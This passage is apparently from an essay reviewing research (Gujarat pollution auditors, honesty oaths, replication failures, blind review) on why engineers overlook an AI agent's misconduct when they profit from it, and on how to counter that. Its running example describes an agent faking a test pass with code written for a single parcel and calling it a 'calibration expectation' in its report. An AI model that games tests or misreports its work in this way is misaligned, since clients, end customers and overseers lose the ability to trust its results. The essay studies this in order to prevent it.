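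Much probably depends on who hires the auditor. In Gujarat, India, industrial plants traditionally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants they audited cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. Auditors under the old system could have taken the same readings with the same instruments, but they depended on the company they were measuring for their next contract. An AI developer that chooses and pays its own auditor would put that auditor in much the same position.

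## Can training, warnings or work design remove the excuse in advance?

The pollution auditors in Gujarat became more honest after researchers changed who hired and paid them. Training staff is cheaper than changing how they are paid. A company could tell them, before any agent misbehaves, that they are likely to judge misconduct more leniently if they profit from it.

In a study by Lu and colleagues, 668 people judged the character of a wrongdoer. Teaching participants about self-interest bias eliminated the bias in their judgments. This fits Miazek and Bocian's suggestion that people must notice the bias before they can correct it.

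Holding people accountable for their judgments didn't reduce the bias in three experiments with a total of 2,239 people. In a final experiment with 641 people, Lu and colleagues combined the lesson with accountability and found no evidence that this worked. Adding accountability shouldn't stop an effective lesson from working, so this result is a reason for caution about the finding that a short lesson can eliminate the bias.

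Lu and colleagues point out that accountability may be especially likely to fail when it involves no outside scrutiny or consequences. A volunteer explaining a rating to a researcher risks nothing, but an engineer who has to explain a special case to the client's programmer could lose the payment.

Other research on accountability is mixed. In an experiment on the related bias toward people we like, participants who had to justify their moral judgments no longer showed the bias. But in an experiment on professional advice, accountability made advisers with a personal stake more biased, possibly because people who expect to explain themselves look harder for arguments for what they already want to do.

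Lu and colleagues also measured only judgments. An engineer could learn about the bias, conclude that the agent cheated, and still keep the bonus. In the simple model of the engineer's decision, training would work by weakening the excuse. With the earlier invented numbers, the excuse removes 60% of the discomfort, and training would have to bring that below 50%. That seems achievable, but nobody has tested whether a lesson about bias leads anyone to report misbehavior.

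### Answering an excuse before anyone uses it

Training can also rebut specific excuses. An experiment on password rules compared messages about punishment with messages that rebutted the excuses that breaking the rules hurts no one, that it is necessary, and that past good behavior makes up for it. Both kinds of message were equally effective at persuading employees not to break the rules.

In *Don't Even Think About It!*, Barlow, Warkentin and colleagues (2018) showed full-time workers up to three short statements, followed by a story about breaking a security policy. One kind of statement explained why the policy mattered, another said other employees would not break it, and a third argued against making excuses. Arguments against excuses strongly reduced workers' stated intention to break the policy, explanations reduced it weakly, and statements about other employees had no effect. When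 the story suggested an excuse, only the arguments against excuses reduced that intention.

That last result is the most relevant to AI, because an agent's report often suggests an excuse. A general explanation of why tests matter may have little effect on a reader whose agent has just described a faked result as a "calibration expectation". A useful message would have to answer the excuse that nobody told the agent to cheat. It might read, "You didn't write those lines, but once you've read them, keeping quiet is your decision."

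These messages have been only partly tested. The workers read a statement, then a story, and said what they would do. The contractor's engineer, by contrast, might have read the same statement in a training course eight months before opening the file.

Some researchers who study security rules warn that a company that treats every reason as an excuse may overlook a bad rule. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, the test did contradict the specification, so an engineer who said "the test is wrong" would have been right. Training should let that engineer disagree, as long as they tell the client.

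### Promising to be honest

Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2024), in *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good*, tested 21 honesty oaths with 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. They used much the same number-sorting tax game as Köbis and colleagues. About a thousand people took each oath, and 953 took none. The table shows some of the results.

| What participants promised | Share who underreported their income |
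|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.3% |
| To "provide honest information in this study" | 27.5% |
| The same, "to earn the trust of my fellow citizens" | 28.8% |
| The same, after declaring "I am an honest person" | 27.8% |
| The same, after acknowledging that misreporting is forbidden | 21.5% |
| To be honest "when reporting my final income from the sorting task" | 18.5% |

The most successful oath named the exact act in which people might cheat. Participants who took it evaded 11.6% of the tax they owed, while those who took no oath evaded 21.9%. Ten of the 21 oaths worked significantly better than no oath, but those that appealed to honor, trust, empathy or good character did not. Zickfeld and colleagues think the specific oaths worked because they left less ambiguity for people to exploit.

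The plain oath in the second row was not among the ten either. None of the others was significantly better than the plain oath once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, so the exact ranking is uncertain. The researchers, outside experts and laypeople all failed to predict the winner, so a manager's guess about which pledge will work best on staff isn't very reliable.

How people took the oath mattered somewhat. The most successful oath raised the share of tax paid by 12.6 percentage points when people typed it out and by 5.0 when they ticked a box. Oaths in general worked slightly better when people took them just before declaring their income than at the start of the study.

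For the contractor's team, this suggests having whoever sends the invoice type out a promise at that moment. It could read, "I have read the code behind every test the agent fixed, and none of it was written to pass one particular test." A general promise to be honest wouldn't be enough, because a lead who has never opened the file could make it sincerely. It is plausible that an oath would also make people look at the code, but the tax game doesn't show this, because its participants already knew what they had earned.

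An oath may also be least effective against lies that seem to benefit everyone in the conversation. *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* reports an experiment in which an oath reduced the share of dishonest messages from 56% to 41%, although the evidence for that overall drop was fairly weak (p = 0.07). The oath cut selfish lies by more than half but had much less effect on lies that benefited both the liar and the listener. The engineer could easily see the faked test as the second kind of lie, since the client gets its program on time and the team gets paid. The delivery company's customers lose, but they aren't part of the conversation.

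A promise to a colleague is probably no substitute for an honesty oath. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, which covers seven studies, found that an oath made people more honest but a commitment to another person did not.

Oaths have been tested, but in games with small stakes. Aarhus University's *A promise is not just a promise* suggests using them for insurance claims and against dishonesty at work, but quotes Zickfeld as saying that future studies still need to show they work in those settings.

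### Two measures that failed

Some well-known ways to make people more honest have not held up. In 2008, Mazar, Amir and Ariely reported that people cheated less after trying to recall the Ten Commandments. Participants searched grids for pairs of numbers that added up to ten, and some could exaggerate how many grids they had solved. Those who had first listed books they read in high school claimed to have solved an average of 4.22 grids, compared with 2.77 for those who had listed commandments.

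Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, repeated this experiment in many laboratories at once. In their main analysis, which covered 19 laboratories and 4,674 people, participants who had recalled the commandments claimed 0.11 more grids than the others. This difference was small, ran opposite to the predicted effect, and could easily have been chance. A company that displays its code of ethics on the login page relies on much the same idea.

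The other failed finding came from a 2012 paper, which reported that people were more honest if they signed a declaration at the top of a form, before filling it in, instead of at the bottom. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) found no such effect in six studies with 5,794 people. All five researchers who wrote the 2012 paper also co-wrote this one. By then, governments around the world had spent time and effort putting the idea into practice.

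The 2012 paper also included data on 13,488 car insurance customers, who reported their odometer readings. Kristal and colleagues noticed that the two groups' readings differed by about 15,000 miles before the experiment began. The blog Data Colada, working with anonymous researchers, later published evidence against the data. The journal then retracted the paper over concerns that someone had fabricated data, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted*.

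Kristal and colleagues stress that they tested where a signature should go, not whether oaths work. Readers may still wonder about the oath trial, because two of its 42 authors, Mazar and Ariely, also co-wrote both of the earlier papers. But Zickfeld alone managed and analyzed the trial's data.

### Changing who judges, and when

Lessons, messages and oaths are meant to influence people who already know what they stand to gain. A company can also change the work itself, so that the person who judges an agent's behavior has less to gain or doesn't yet know about the gain.

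| Change | Support | On the refund project |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the act before learning who gains | Partly tested, with advisers | A programmer from another project grades the added lines without knowing that a payment depends on them. |
| Give an explicit rule in place of a goal | Tested, in dice games and with coding agents | The lead tells the agent to leave a test failing if it can't find a general solution. |
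| Name a reviewer outside the bonus pool | Partly tested, with pollution auditors | A tester on fixed pay reads every file the agent changed overnight. |
| Decide the response in advance | Only plausible | The team agrees in the first week to tell the client about any faked test within a day. |
| Pay for an honest failure | Only plausible | The client pays most of the fee for 199 passes and a clear report of the failure. |

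*Bribing the Self* (Gneezy and colleagues, 2020) studied advisers who earned money by recommending a particular option. Advisers who judged the quality of the options before learning which one paid them gave less biased advice than those who knew about the payment from the start, presumably because it is harder to talk yourself out of an honest opinion once you have formed it.

An AI company could grade incidents the same way. Someone with no part in the decision would remove the customer's name, the release date and any sign of whether the behavior raised or lowered a test score. A reviewer would then write down how serious the behavior was, and only afterward learn who benefits. If the reviewer later changes the grade, the record should keep both grades.

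This will be harder with AI than with the advisers' options. Reward hacking nearly always makes results look better, so an experienced reviewer can guess who gains. At a small contractor, everyone may already know about the bonus. Even so, a programmer who hasn't spent all week waiting for that test to pass should more easily see that a few lines written for a single parcel aren't a real fix.

By the time the engineer finds the lines, the bonus has already arrived, so the engineer can't judge the AI's behavior before benefiting from it. The closest substitute is for the team to decide what it will do before there is anything to excuse. A team that writes its rule in the first week is in a similar position to the Polish students who only imagined having their fines waived, so it will probably write a stricter rule than it would after getting paid. This is an inference from one small study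 about library fines.

Explicit rules have better support, from both Köbis's dice experiments and the clarifying sentence in Ozer and Nti's coding tasks. The oath trial is consistent with this, since its most effective oath also named a specific act.

Someone still has to check whether a rule about the agent worked. *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) argues that people can't simply decide to be impartial. In three experiments, one of them with professional auditors, people's judgments leaned toward the side they were affiliated with, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgments matched their public ones, which suggests that they believed what they said. Paying the project lead a little extra for accurate reviews would probably not remove this bias.

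Asking the lead to declare the bonus might make matters worse. *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* (Church and Kuang, 2009) cites earlier research in which disclosing a conflict of interest made people feel entitled to act on it. A lead who has told the client "we get a bonus if this passes" may feel that the client has had fair warning.

It is better to give the review to someone who doesn't share the bonus, and to name that person so that nobody can assume someone else is checking. Accountability failed in Lu's experiments, so naming a reviewer may do little by itself, and the client should also see what the reviewer writes. A tester from another team is still affiliated with the contractor. A programmer at the delivery company would be more independent and has a reason to care about the refunds, but would need access to the code and time to read it.

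The main reason for silence on the refund project is that an honest report earns nothing, and none of these changes fixes that. The client could fix it by paying part of the fee when the team honestly reports a failure. With the earlier invented numbers, the engineer reports the faked test if staying silent gains less than 8.8, and it currently gains the whole bonus of 10. Letting an honest team keep a little over 12% of its bonus would therefore be enough. The client could reasonably object that a contractor paid for passing 199 tests may not try hard to pass the last one. To address this, it could hold back enough of the fee to make a real repair worth the extra week.
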